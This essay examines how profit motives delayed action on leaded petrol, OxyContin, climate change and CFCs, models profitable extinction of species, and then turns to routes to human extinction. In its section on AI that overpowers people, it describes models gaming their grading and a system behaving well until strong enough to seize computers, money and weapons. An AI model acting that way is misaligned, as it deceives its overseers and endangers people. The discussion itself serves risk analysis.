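In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to fuel stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Scientists at Harvard, Yale and MIT warned them that the additive was poisonous. When the US Public Health Service asked about the danger, the chemist Thomas Midgley replied that the company had considered it seriously but had no experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. That year, Midgley calculated that it could earn about $36 million annually (Kovarik, *Ethyl*,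 2005).

In October 1924, workers making the fuel additive tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil refinery began to hallucinate and became violent. Kovarik counts seven deaths there and at least twelve at two other plants. The companies' main defence was that nothing else would stop engine knock. In April 1925, Midgley told fellow chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only material available. But he had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene also reduced knock, and Standard Oil was selling a benzene blend.

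In 1926 a committee of medical experts found "no good grounds" for banning leaded gasoline, though it warned that wider use might prove more dangerous and asked for further research. The industry paid for most of that research for the next 40 years. Robert Kehoe, who led it, was also the medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive. He argued that lead was harmless below a certain level. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had encountered lead contamination while measuring the age of the Earth, reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. He lost his research funding as a result, but later samples of Arctic ice supported his finding.

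Regulators then began to restrict leaded petrol, and carmakers also had reason to drop it because lead ruins catalytic converters. Japan became the first country to ban it completely, in 1986, according to Our World in Data. In 2002, 117 countries still used it, and the last, Algeria, stopped in July 2021. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates that the ban prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths each year. The UN agency does not explain the calculation, so the figure is best treated as rough.

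### OxyContin and a paperwork rule

To estimate how many of the deaths from a product a company caused by promoting it, researchers need to compare similar places where the company promoted it more and less. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison for OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller that Purdue Pharma launched in 1996.

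Purdue falsely told doctors that OxyContin was less prone to abuse than other opioids, and promoted it for ordinary chronic pain as well as cancer. Sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 2000. California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to prescribe such drugs on triplicate forms, with one copy going to a state agency. Purdue's focus groups found that doctors in these states had little interest in OxyContin, and the market researchers advised Purdue to promote it only in other states.

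Pharmacies and hospitals in the five states received less than half as much OxyContin per person as those in other states. Overdose deaths followed similar trends in both groups before 1996, then rose much faster in the states without the form. Alpert and colleagues estimate that if those states had required the form when the drug was launched, they would have had 34 per cent fewer overdose deaths and 45 per cent fewer opioid deaths between 1996 and 2017.

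Purdue's early marketing is a more likely explanation for the gap in deaths than the form making doctors more careful with all opioids. Indiana and Michigan had dropped their forms two years before the launch, and their deaths rose about as fast as in states that had never had one. The five states had also dropped theirs by 2004, yet the gap remained. A lawyer for the company blamed doctors who wrote improper prescriptions and people who supplied drugs illegally.

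Opioid overdoses killed almost 500,000 Americans between 1999 and 2019. In 2007, Purdue paid more than $600 million in fines for misleading advertising of OxyContin, but the drug brought in $3.1 billion in 2010 alone. That year the company replaced the pill with one that was harder to abuse. Deaths from heroin and fentanyl then rose faster in the states where Purdue had sold the most OxyContin, probably because many users had switched.

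### Exxon's forecasts

By 1977, Exxon's scientists were warning its executives about potentially catastrophic global warming. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications to find out how much the company understood. It identified 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003 and compared them with observed temperatures.

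Between 63 and 83 per cent of the warming projections by Exxon's scientists matched observed warming within the margin of error. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as those from academic and government models. The scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. In March 2000, ExxonMobil ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science".

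This accuracy makes it hard to excuse the company's public statements as honest mistakes. But Supran and colleagues also found that Exxon knew about as much as academic and government scientists, who published their results. Governments could have acted without seeing Exxon's files. The company's secrecy therefore explains less of the delay than its public campaign of doubt, though the two together don't explain all of it.

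Most estimates of deaths from fossil fuels count deaths from air pollution, not from the climate change Exxon predicted. In 2021 Erin McDuffie and colleagues attributed about 1 million deaths a year to air pollution from fossil fuels, while Karn Vohra and colleagues attributed 8.7 million deaths to it in 2018. They disagreed mainly about how deadly fine particles are. The World Health Organization has projected that climate change will cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. Nobody has shown how many of these deaths Exxon could have prevented by being honest.

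### When investors buy a nursing home

Nursing homes allow a closer look at financial extraction because a home's owner can change while its service stays the same. Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money, make the company responsible for the debt, and usually aim to sell it within three to seven years. For example, the Carlyle Group bought the HCR ManorCare chain for about $6.3 billion in 2007 and sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion four years later. The chain then had to rent the homes it had owned, and it went bankrupt in 2018.

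*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,674 American nursing homes that private equity firms bought, using records of 4.2 million short-stay patients. It compared changes at each home after its purchase with changes at other for-profit homes over the same years. Because all the homes were run for profit, the comparison separates the effect of private equity ownership from that of ordinary profit-seeking.

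In a simple version of this comparison, deaths rose by only about 2 per cent. But the homes took in healthier patients after the purchase, which could hide worse care. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the difference between each patient's distance to the nearest private equity home and their distance to the nearest other home. People tend to choose a home nearby, and those who lived closer to a private equity home were no sicker than the rest.

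Of the patients who lived relatively close to a private equity home, 24 per cent went to one, compared with 4 per cent of the others. Suppose the death rate was 0.4 percentage points higher in the closer group. If distance affects deaths only through the choice of home, the 20-point difference in that choice must account for the extra deaths, so going to a private equity home raises the risk by:

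0.4 ÷ 0.20 = 2 percentage points

The 0.4 is invented, but the full analysis found an increase of about 2 percentage points, or 11 per cent of the average death rate. On average, about one patient in six dies during the stay or within 90 days of leaving. Applied to every stay in these homes, the estimate implies about 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, put the increase at 10 per cent and the deaths at 20,150.

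The homes' accounts suggest that the money went to interest payments, which more than tripled, and to rent and fees to the owners, which also rose. Nursing assistants' hours per patient fell by 3 per cent, and the homes' reported profits did not change.

Later studies mostly had similar findings. *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* (Braun, Jung and colleagues, 2021) found that long-stay residents of private equity-owned homes had 11.1 per cent more emergency visits and 8.7 per cent more hospital admissions for conditions that good care can often prevent. *Care or Profit?* (Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies and found links between private equity ownership and higher mortality, though some care processes improved. However, *Comparative Performance of Private Equity–Owned US Nursing Homes During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Braun, Yun and colleagues,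 2020) found no significant difference in deaths. It compared homes at one point in time, so it could not account for differences that existed before private equity firms bought them.

The mortality estimate is strong evidence about the nursing homes that investors chose to buy, but it may not apply to other homes. It also applies only loosely to AI, because patients near the end of life can't easily compare homes and the government pays most of the bills. The new owners also leave the homes with heavy debt, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have raised most of their money by selling shares.

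### Why DuPont gave up CFCs

Sometimes a company's interests have helped to end a harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but meanwhile it lobbied for delay. According to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005), DuPont spent about $70 million on research into substitutes in the late 1970s, then withdrew the funding because customers would not pay more while CFCs remained available.

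British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and the next year DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that the company's commercial position made it easier to support limits. The main CFCs had earned little since American consumers turned against them in spray cans. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies could make them. Buyers would accept the price because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. DuPont also expected strict American rules if it did nothing, and a treaty would bind its European rivals too.

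DuPont said it had followed the science in deciding to stop making chlorofluorocarbons. In early March 1988 its chairman still refused to stop production. About three weeks later, after an international panel reported that ozone had fallen by up to 3 per cent over some populated areas of the United States and Europe, the company announced that it would stop, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported. The timing suggests that the evidence mattered, but DuPont's work on substitutes had already made stopping much cheaper.

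The profits were also less certain than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, and Congress taxed windfall profits on CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the large producers still gained from regulation. The prospect of profit contributed to the agreement but could not have replaced it, because the market for substitutes depended on the law.

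The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve production, and a 1990 revision required them to end it. The treaty has since halted 99 per cent of the world's production of ozone-destroying chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). UN scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

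### How long it took

| Product | Early warning | Turning point | Years between | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Studies in 1950 | American ruling on deception in 2006 | 56 | Research, taxes, advertising limits, courts |
| Leaded petrol | Scientists' letters in 1922 | First complete national ban in 1986 | 64 | Independent research, regulation, catalytic converters |
| OxyContin | Reports of widespread abuse by 2000 | Harder-to-abuse pill in 2010 | 10 | Lawsuits and a new pill, though users switched drugs |
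| Fossil fuels | Exxon's internal warnings in 1977 | None yet | 49 so far | Regulation and cheaper clean energy, in part |
| CFCs | Molina and Rowland's paper in 1974 | Montreal Protocol in 1987 | 13 | Research, public alarm, regulation, profitable substitutes |

The turning points are partly a matter of judgement, since smoking was falling in many countries long before 2006 and leaded petrol remained in use for 35 years after Japan's ban. But a substitute alone was clearly not enough to end the use of a harmful product. Alcohol could already replace lead in petrol in the 1920s, yet General Motors expected to earn more from lead. CFCs were phased out faster partly because the companies that sold them could also sell their replacement.

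### From millions of deaths to extinction

These cases are strong evidence that private returns can fail to reflect a danger, and that companies will delay protection even when they understand the harm precisely. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because critics pick the worst industries. Commercial aviation would be a more hopeful example.

Other profitable industries have caused mass death, but this is little direct evidence that an industry could cause human extinction. Tobacco kills about one person in 1,200 each year, and the world's population has more than tripled since 1950. An industry could cause deaths at this rate indefinitely without ending the species. Extinction would need a different mechanism, not just the same harm on a larger scale.

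Correction also depended on survivors, as scientists counted the dead, families sued, and voters demanded new laws. Even for CFCs, getting from a theory to a treaty took 13 years. That is almost nine times as long as the 18-month takeoff period in Gan's model of the AI race, so the same process would be too slow. If the first failure killed everyone, no one would be left to make corrections. However, the short takeoff and the fatal first failure are both assumptions that cannot be tested against the history of these industries. AI systems have already failed in smaller ways, as in the attack on Hugging Face, and people can learn from those failures.

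Some of the old tactics could work for AI companies. A voluntary agreement such as the White House Accord can postpone a law, and a company that tests its own models has some control over the evidence, as Ethyl did. Neither practice proves bad faith. Unlike tobacco executives, the leaders of AI companies warn the public about the danger themselves, which makes them more like DuPont in 1986, when it asked for rules that would bind its rivals. But DuPont had a safer product to sell instead, and no AI company yet has a safer kind of superintelligence that would earn more than the dangerous kind.

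The world was also lucky with CFCs. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his 1995 lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. If manufacturers had used bromine instead, he argued, severe ozone loss would have appeared worldwide in the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to explain it. When the industry chose chlorine, nobody had considered what either element would do to the ozone layer.

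## Has extraction wiped out species or societies?

Tobacco and lead killed millions of people without threatening the human species, but commercial hunters have wiped out entire animal species. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark proved that killing off an entire animal population can be the most profitable choice, even for a sole owner with no competitors.

### When killing every animal pays best

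A live whale is a kind of investment, because it breeds. Clark's owner compares the return on this investment with the interest they could earn by selling the whale and saving the money. A common formula for a population's yearly growth is:

growth = r × x × (1 − x/K)

Here *x* is the number of animals, *K* is the most their habitat can support, and *r* is how fast they multiply when they are few and food is plentiful. Growth is highest when the population is half of *K*.

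Clark and De Pree (1979), in *A Simple Linear Model for the Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resources*, derive a general rule for how many animals to keep. If catching them costs nothing, the rule becomes:

x = K/2 × (1 − d/r)

The discount rate, *d*, is the interest rate the owner could earn elsewhere. If *r* is 5 per cent and *d* is 3 per cent, the owner keeps 0.2*K*, a fifth of the natural maximum. If *d* is 5 per cent or more, the owner keeps none.

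Suppose someone owns 50,000 whales in a sea that could support 100,000, and each whale sells for $10,000. The owner can sell some of them now, put the money in a bank, and then catch only as many each year as are born. The yearly income would be:

| Whales kept | Income at 3 per cent interest | Income at 5 per cent interest |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 20,000 | $17 million | $23 million |
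| None | $15 million | $25 million |

The result depends on a constant whale price. If the price rises by 2 per cent a year, each living whale also gains that much in value. An owner who could earn 5 per cent at a bank would then act as if the interest rate were 3 per cent, and keep 20,000 whales.

Whether extinction is worthwhile also depends on other assumptions. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, found that if profit does not rise in proportion to the catch, high interest rates may make extinction worthwhile only when the population is already small. Strulik (2017) showed that the danger disappears if people discount the distant future at a lower rate than the near future but never change their plans as a result. But *Optimal sustainable harvesting of populations in random environments* (2018) cites an earlier finding that random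 changes in population size can make extinction the best choice even when the interest rate is below Clark's limit.

### The cost of catching the last ones

Whales become harder to find as their numbers fall. Suppose the cost of catching one is inversely proportional to the number left, and equals the selling price when only a tenth of the natural maximum remains. With *r* still at 5 per cent, Clark and De Pree's formulas give these results:

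| | Share of K kept if catching is free | Share of K kept if the cost rises |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, no discounting | 50% | 55% |
| Owner, 3 per cent discount rate | 20% | 34% |
| Owner, 5 per cent discount rate | 0% | 25% |
| Owner, 10 per cent discount rate | 0% | 16% |
| Open access | 0% | 10% |

Under open access, nobody owns the whales. A crew that spares one leaves it for a rival, much as Grace's imaginary AI developer expects somebody else to deploy the dangerous model anyway, so the crews keep hunting until there is no profit left. *The Conservation and Exploitation of Vulnerable Resources* explains that this has the same result as ownership by someone with an infinite discount rate. Private ownership usually protects a species better, but it can still end in extinction if the owner is impatient enough and the last animals are cheap to catch.

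Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, argued that it never pays to catch the last few animals of a species if the cost of catching them rises without limit. He was answering the economist Vernon Smith, who had argued that it could be best to wipe out any species that breeds slowly enough. Sinn gave two exceptions. Animals that gather in herds or shoals, such as the Peruvian anchovy, may stay cheap to catch until the end. A species may also die out once its numbers fall below a minimum, for example because the remaining animals cannot find mates.

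*Open Access and Extinction* (Berck, 1979) argues that under open access, a species' survival depends only on this minimum and the smallest population worth hunting. In the example above, hunting stays profitable until a tenth of the natural number is left. If the species needs a fifth to recover, hunters will reduce it below that level, and it will die out even if they then stop.

### Buffalo and whales

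In 1865, 10 to 15 million American buffalo still roamed the Great Plains, and nobody owned them, according to Taylor and Weder's *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions* (2023). Around 1871, British tanners learned to turn buffalo hides into strong leather, which made every animal commercially valuable. A crew of four could take 1,500 hides a month, worth about $4,500, when a ranch hand earned $50. Hunters killed nearly all the buffalo in little more than ten years, and in 1888 a Smithsonian expedition found perhaps 100. Charles Goodnight, a Texas rancher, was already keeping some on his land, so private ownership helped to save the species after open access had almost destroyed it.

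Whalers came almost as close to wiping out a species. *Bioeconomics and the Bowhead Whale* estimates that one population of bowheads fell from between 11,000 and 18,000 in 1848 to between 1,000 and 3,500 in 1914. *An economic history and analysis of pelagic whaling* (Clark and Lamberson, 1982) reports that the industry expanded greatly after Norwegian companies introduced factory ships in 1926, and that it depleted one stock after another. The International Whaling Commission had only limited success until it adopted a new policy in 1975, and by 1980 it had banned the killing of most baleen whales. Trevor Branch and colleagues estimated in 2004 that Antarctic blue whales had fallen from about 239,000 to about 360 by 1973. They have slowly recovered since, and no species of great whale has died out.

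The disasters of whaling are mostly evidence about open access, because fleets from several countries competed for whales that none of them owned. The journalist Jeremy Cherfas, in *The price of whales*, calls these disasters "entirely rational responses to the motive of maximising profits", but the fleets included Soviet ships, which had no private shareholders. Clark's theorem concerns a sole owner, and it applied to blue whales only at very high interest rates. Clark calculated that if the whales could multiply by 10 per cent a year, an interest rate above 21 per cent would make killing them all profitable, provided that even the last one sold for more than it cost to catch.

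Some evidence from fisheries suggests that the theorem's conditions are uncommon. In *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007) studied four fisheries, including one for the slow-growing orange roughy. In each, the most profitable stock was larger than the stock that would yield the most fish. University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) presents this as contrary to Clark's work. The finding counts against applying his warning to every fishery, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which holds only when costs are low enough and the owner is impatient enough.

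Profit-seeking through markets has helped cause extinctions. Taylor and Weder give the example of the passenger pigeon, whose flocks hunters could find more quickly once the telegraph carried news of them. But hunting can cause extinction without markets. In *The Primitive Hunter Culture, Pleistocene Extinction, and the Rise of Agriculture*, Smith (1975) suggests that prehistoric people hunted mammoths and other large animals to extinction for similar reasons. These animals took little effort to kill, provided a lot of meat, bred slowly and belonged to nobody.

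### Why the theorem does not apply directly to people

The owner in Clark's model can kill the last whale and retire on the interest, because the bank, the customers and the crew are still there. Human extinction would kill the owners, their customers and their workers too. Nobody would be left to pay the interest or spend it, so the comparison behind the theorem would not apply.

Whalers also differ from AI companies in motive, because they make money by selling the whales they kill. An AI company would earn nothing from killing people, so if its product killed everyone, that would be a side effect of its business. The externality described earlier explains this risk better than Clark's theorem does.

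The part about impatience does apply to human extinction. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a loss 50 years away counts for less than a hundredth of the same loss today. Someone who applied that rate to their own survival, or their children's, might accept a distant catastrophe in return for an early profit. In *The Economic Incentives Underlying Resource and Environmental Depletion*, Clark and Yoshimura (2015) draw a looser comparison between overharvesting and the global economic crisis. They see short-term profit overriding concern for sustainability in both.

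### A model in which inequality destroys a society

People can also exhaust the resources that their own society depends on. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, adapt a model of wolves and rabbits, with people as the wolves and nature as the rabbits. They divide the people into commoners, who do all the work, and elites, who live off it. Four equations describe what happens each year:

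- The number of commoners rises with births and falls with deaths. Their death rate climbs from 1 to as much as 7 per cent when there is not enough stored wealth to feed them.
- The number of elites changes in the same way, but each consumes up to 100 times as much as a commoner, so they starve much later.
- Nature regrows like Clark's whales, and the commoners use it up.
- Wealth grows with what the commoners produce and shrinks with what everyone consumes.

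The outcome depends on inequality and on how much of nature each worker uses up. In the following results, a depletion rate of 1 is the rate that supports the most people in a society without elites:

| Society | Depletion rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No elites | 1 | The population settles at its highest sustainable level |
| No elites | 2.5 | It overshoots, then settles at a lower level |
| No elites | 4 | It booms and collapses again and again |
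| No elites | 5.5 | It collapses completely |
| Elites consume 100 times as much | 1 | It collapses after several centuries, though nature recovers |
| Elites consume 100 times as much | 15 | It collapses quickly, along with nature |

Overuse of nature can destroy a society of equals, and inequality can destroy one that uses nature sustainably. Motesharrei and colleagues point out that stored wealth protects the elites at first, so they may see no reason to change until it is too late. But they found that an unequal society could last if elites consumed only ten times as much as commoners and had a much lower birth rate.

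If birth rates are equal and elites get even 1 per cent more than commoners, the model has no steady state that includes both groups. Elites always have a lower death rate when food is short, so their numbers keep growing until the commoners can't support them. Nobody in the model can move between classes, and the elites' share never changes in response to a revolt or a famine. The collapse therefore follows largely from these assumptions and is poor evidence that inequality causes collapse in real societies.

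Motesharrei and colleagues acknowledge that they held inequality constant, and describe their scenarios as "thought experiments" rather than descriptions of particular societies. They also assume that the good and bad effects of technology on resource use cancel out. In *The HANDY model of human and nature dynamics*, a critical review for a socialist website, Guelpa (2014) notes that the study covers everything from simple egalitarian groups to contemporary capitalism. That range is very broad for a model with four equations. Some news coverage gave the work extra authority by calling it a NASA study. According to MAHB, an environmental network based at Stanford, the study was independent, though a small NASA grant helped fund the model.

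The HANDY model counts emigration as part of the death rate, so even a complete collapse, in which the population falls to zero, could mean that people had moved away rather than died.

### Kemp's case against hierarchy

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, bases a similar argument on history. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) examines more than 440 past societies, according to The Greatest Books' *Goliath's Curse by Luke Kemp*. He calls a society a "goliath" if its elite dominates other people and tries to expand its territory. According to Peace Magazine's *Goliath’s Curse*, a goliath may be as small as a city-state or as large as the Ottoman Empire. His publisher, Penguin, says he blames the fall of these societies on inequality, extractive institutions, corruption and overexpansion.

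In a 2023 book chapter, "Diminishing Returns on Extraction", Kemp argued that extraction gradually makes a society fragile. Elites fight each other for wealth and office while most people become poorer, so the society is less able to survive a drought or an invasion. His use of "extraction" is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's use of "extractive", and much broader than shifting the risk of a new technology onto strangers.

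Kemp's evidence includes the lifespans of states and the condition of skeletons. He estimates that the largest empires lasted 155 years on average. A 2023 study by Marten Scheffer, Kemp and colleagues examined more than 300 pre-modern states and found that their risk of ending rose for about the first two centuries and then levelled off. Publishers Weekly's review of *Goliath's Curse* mentions women's deformed knees and toes, which Kemp attributes to long hours of grinding grain in early farming societies. He also notes that people grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell, which suggests that its end may have improved some lives.

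These findings fit his theory, but other theories could explain them too. States might become fragile with age because they run out of good land or because their neighbours copy their weapons. Almost every large state had a powerful elite, so the fall of most of these states doesn't show that elites were the cause. A stronger test would compare states that faced similar droughts or invasions but had different levels of inequality.

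Resilience's otherwise favourable review, *Goliath’s Curse* (2026), criticises Kemp for not identifying a way forward. This is fair criticism of the book as a guide to politics, but it has no bearing on whether he is right about the past.

### Did Easter Island destroy itself?

Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, is the most famous supposed case of a society destroying itself. In *Collapse* (2005), Jared Diamond argued that its people cut down their forests, partly to move their giant statues, and could no longer build canoes for deep-sea fishing. He thought that the population had reached 15,000 or more, and that hunger, war and cannibalism had greatly reduced it before the first Europeans arrived in 1722. Leigh repeats the deforestation story in the lecture that the Australian Treasury published, and Motesharrei and colleagues use the island as an example of a society that exhausted nature.

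Easter Island's forests disappeared, but the evidence for a population collapse before 1722 is now weak. The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo have argued that rats helped to destroy the forest by eating palm nuts, and that the population was never very large. In 2024 Dylan Davis, Hunt, Lipo and colleagues used satellite images to map the gardens where islanders grew crops among stones. They found that the gardens covered less than a fifth of the area in the lowest earlier estimate, enough to help support about 3,000 people but not 15,000. Early European visitors also estimated the population at a few thousand.

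Ancient DNA also indicates that the collapse Diamond described probably did not happen. In 2024, Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues analysed the genomes of 15 islanders who had lived between about 1670 and 1950. A severe population crash leaves traces in the DNA of later generations, because they descend from fewer people. The researchers found no sign of a crash in the 1600s, and the population seemed to have grown steadily until the 1860s. The analysis could have missed a smaller decline.

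Easter Island's documented collapse came in the 1860s and 1870s, and people seeking profit caused much of it. In 1862 and 1863 slave traders from Peru took about 1,500 islanders, at least a third of the population, to sell as labour. The few who returned brought smallpox. Many others later left for Tahiti and Mangareva, and by 1877 only about 110 people remained on the island. Several thousand Rapanui are alive today.

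This also weakens the case for the mathematical models. In 1998 the economists James Brander and Scott Taylor built a simpler predecessor of HANDY and found that it could plausibly explain the island's supposed rise and fall. If that fall never happened, their result mainly shows that such a model can fit a mistaken history.

### Collapse and extinction

Other historical collapses were severe, but most left many survivors. Motesharrei and colleagues cite estimates that populations in Neolithic Europe fell by 30 to 60 per cent, and that the Mexican cities of Teotihuacan and Monte Albán shrank to about a quarter of their peak within a few generations. They also quote Diamond's estimate that 90 to 99 per cent of the Maya disappeared after the year 800. Yet millions of Maya live in Mexico and Central America today. Their kings and many of their cities vanished, but farmers survived or moved and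 kept their languages.

Very small communities have sometimes disappeared. Polynesians lived for several centuries on Henderson Island, a remote Pacific island with little fresh water. They died out or left after trade with neighbouring islands stopped. They probably never numbered more than about a hundred, so an epidemic or a few bad years could have killed them all, which would not happen to a large population spread over many places.

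Kemp warns that the next collapse could be worse because we now live in a single global goliath, with nuclear weapons and interdependent economies. He may be right that more people would die than in any earlier collapse, since few people in rich countries can grow their own food and there would be no unaffected region to send help. But the historical cases offer little evidence that a collapse would lead to extinction. Even in a worldwide collapse, some people would live in places where they could farm, fish or herd animals without much outside help.

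## How could commercial harm become human extinction?

Writers on extinction risk describe four main ways a commercial product or industry might contribute to human extinction. The pursuit of profit makes parts of each more likely, but none would lead to extinction unless something largely unrelated to markets also went wrong.

### AI systems that overpower people

A company could train an AI system that ends up pursuing a goal nobody intended, because developers don't write a model's goals into it directly. They reward it for good results, and it may learn some other way of earning the reward. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training with human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

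A capable system with a harmless-looking goal can become dangerous, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without people interfering. The system might behave well until it was strong enough to stop doing so. It would then take control of computers, money, factories or weapons, and people would fail to stop it. They would die because the system attacked them, or because its projects ruined the conditions they need to live. A. Nobody's essay treats roughly this sequence as inevitable.

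Commercial pressure pushes companies to make AI more autonomous and to develop it faster. An agent that works for a week without asking permission is worth more to a customer than one that keeps stopping, but every request for permission is a chance to notice a problem. Companies also want AI to do their research, since a lab that automated it could pull ahead of its rivals. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of the researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, though those at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the frontier labs.

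Alignment also has to fail, and its difficulty doesn't depend on who funds the work. If alignment is easy, even companies in a hurry will build systems that do what people intend. If it is impossible, a public laboratory that takes its time will fail too, only later. Commercial haste matters most if the problem is solvable but solving it takes years.

According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Several approaches together could do better. If two independent approaches each had a 40 per cent chance, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one worked. But the current approaches might well fail for the same reason. Patel describes a hope that AI systems will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving.

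### Firms and states that stop needing people

AI could also leave people powerless without disobeying anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they can't run without people. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Even a dictator depends on officials and on soldiers who might refuse an order.

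Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at almost everything. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that lets machines decide faster. Firms and students expect this and invest less in human skills, so machines replace people sooner. Wages may rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a few years of rising wages would not disprove the theory. Meanwhile, governments collect more of their revenue from AI companies and use machines to keep order, so they have less reason to listen to citizens.

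Nobody has to plan any of this, and fixing one part can weaken another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. Butterick fears a similar arrangement in which companies, rather than the state, provide for people.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a government funded by AI to one funded by oil. Most governments get richer when their citizens do, so they have a financial reason to build schools and roads. A government with oil can get rich from a few wells and ports, so it has less reason to educate its citizens. This is one explanation for the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with valuable resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil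 runs out and an oil state still needs people to run it.

If other governments come to rely on AI companies for revenue as heavily as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil, The Intelligence Curse would count it as a sign that the curse is taking hold. Oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's government revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. In the average OECD country, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in 2022.

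But oil states differ widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar natural resource incomes between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 per person, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per person.

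Drago and Laine doubt that a government with AI surveillance and drones would have much to fear from a revolt. They also think, rightly, that few countries are as well governed as Norway, but a country can avoid the fate of Equatorial Guinea without being governed that well.

### From losing power to dying

People can lose power and still live comfortably, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In "absolute disempowerment", people cannot meet their basic needs even though the economy is rich. That could happen if machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a household spends a tenth of its income on food. If its income rises by 2 per cent a year and the price of food by 7 per cent, food will cost its entire income after about 48 years. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from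 lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. It suggests that much of the protection would have to come from making sure people's needs are met.

Even during mass starvation, the species would survive if the owners of the machines stayed in control and fed themselves, however badly they treated everyone else. Neglect by the state doesn't usually cause a country's people to die out or leave, either. Equatorial Guinea's population, for example, has more than doubled since the country began producing oil in the 1990s. Disempowerment could end in extinction only if the owners also lost control and nobody had the power to keep even a little farmland for people.

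Readers raised similar doubts when the essays appeared on the forum LessWrong. One commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* argued that an AI able to run the whole economy would already be dangerously capable. The commenter expected uncontrollable systems to "get rid of us", and so found it hard to worry about jobs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will progress without interruption while people steadily lose power. This is a large assumption, because people who lost their jobs could still vote, strike and obstruct new data centres for years before machines could police them all.

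### Engineered pandemics

Better tools for biology let more people do work that once needed a large laboratory. Someone might use them to create a dangerous disease, on purpose or by accident, and it might spread around the world before anyone could contain it. Companies add to this danger when they sell powerful tools widely and check their customers too little. They have an incentive to do so because checks cost money and turn some buyers away.

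A market can make dangerous tools cheaper, but human extinction would still require somebody to want to kill on that scale or to make a terrible mistake. The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme without private investors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from one of its facilities and killed at least 66 people.

The disease would also have to reach everyone. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, American Samoa kept ships out and recorded no deaths from the disease, while neighbouring Western Samoa let a ship land and lost about a fifth of its people. Scientists think a fungal disease has wiped out about 90 species of frogs and other amphibians, but those animals couldn't impose a quarantine as people can. An engineered disease might be worse than any natural one, so the history of natural diseases is only limited reassurance.

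### Ecological overshoot
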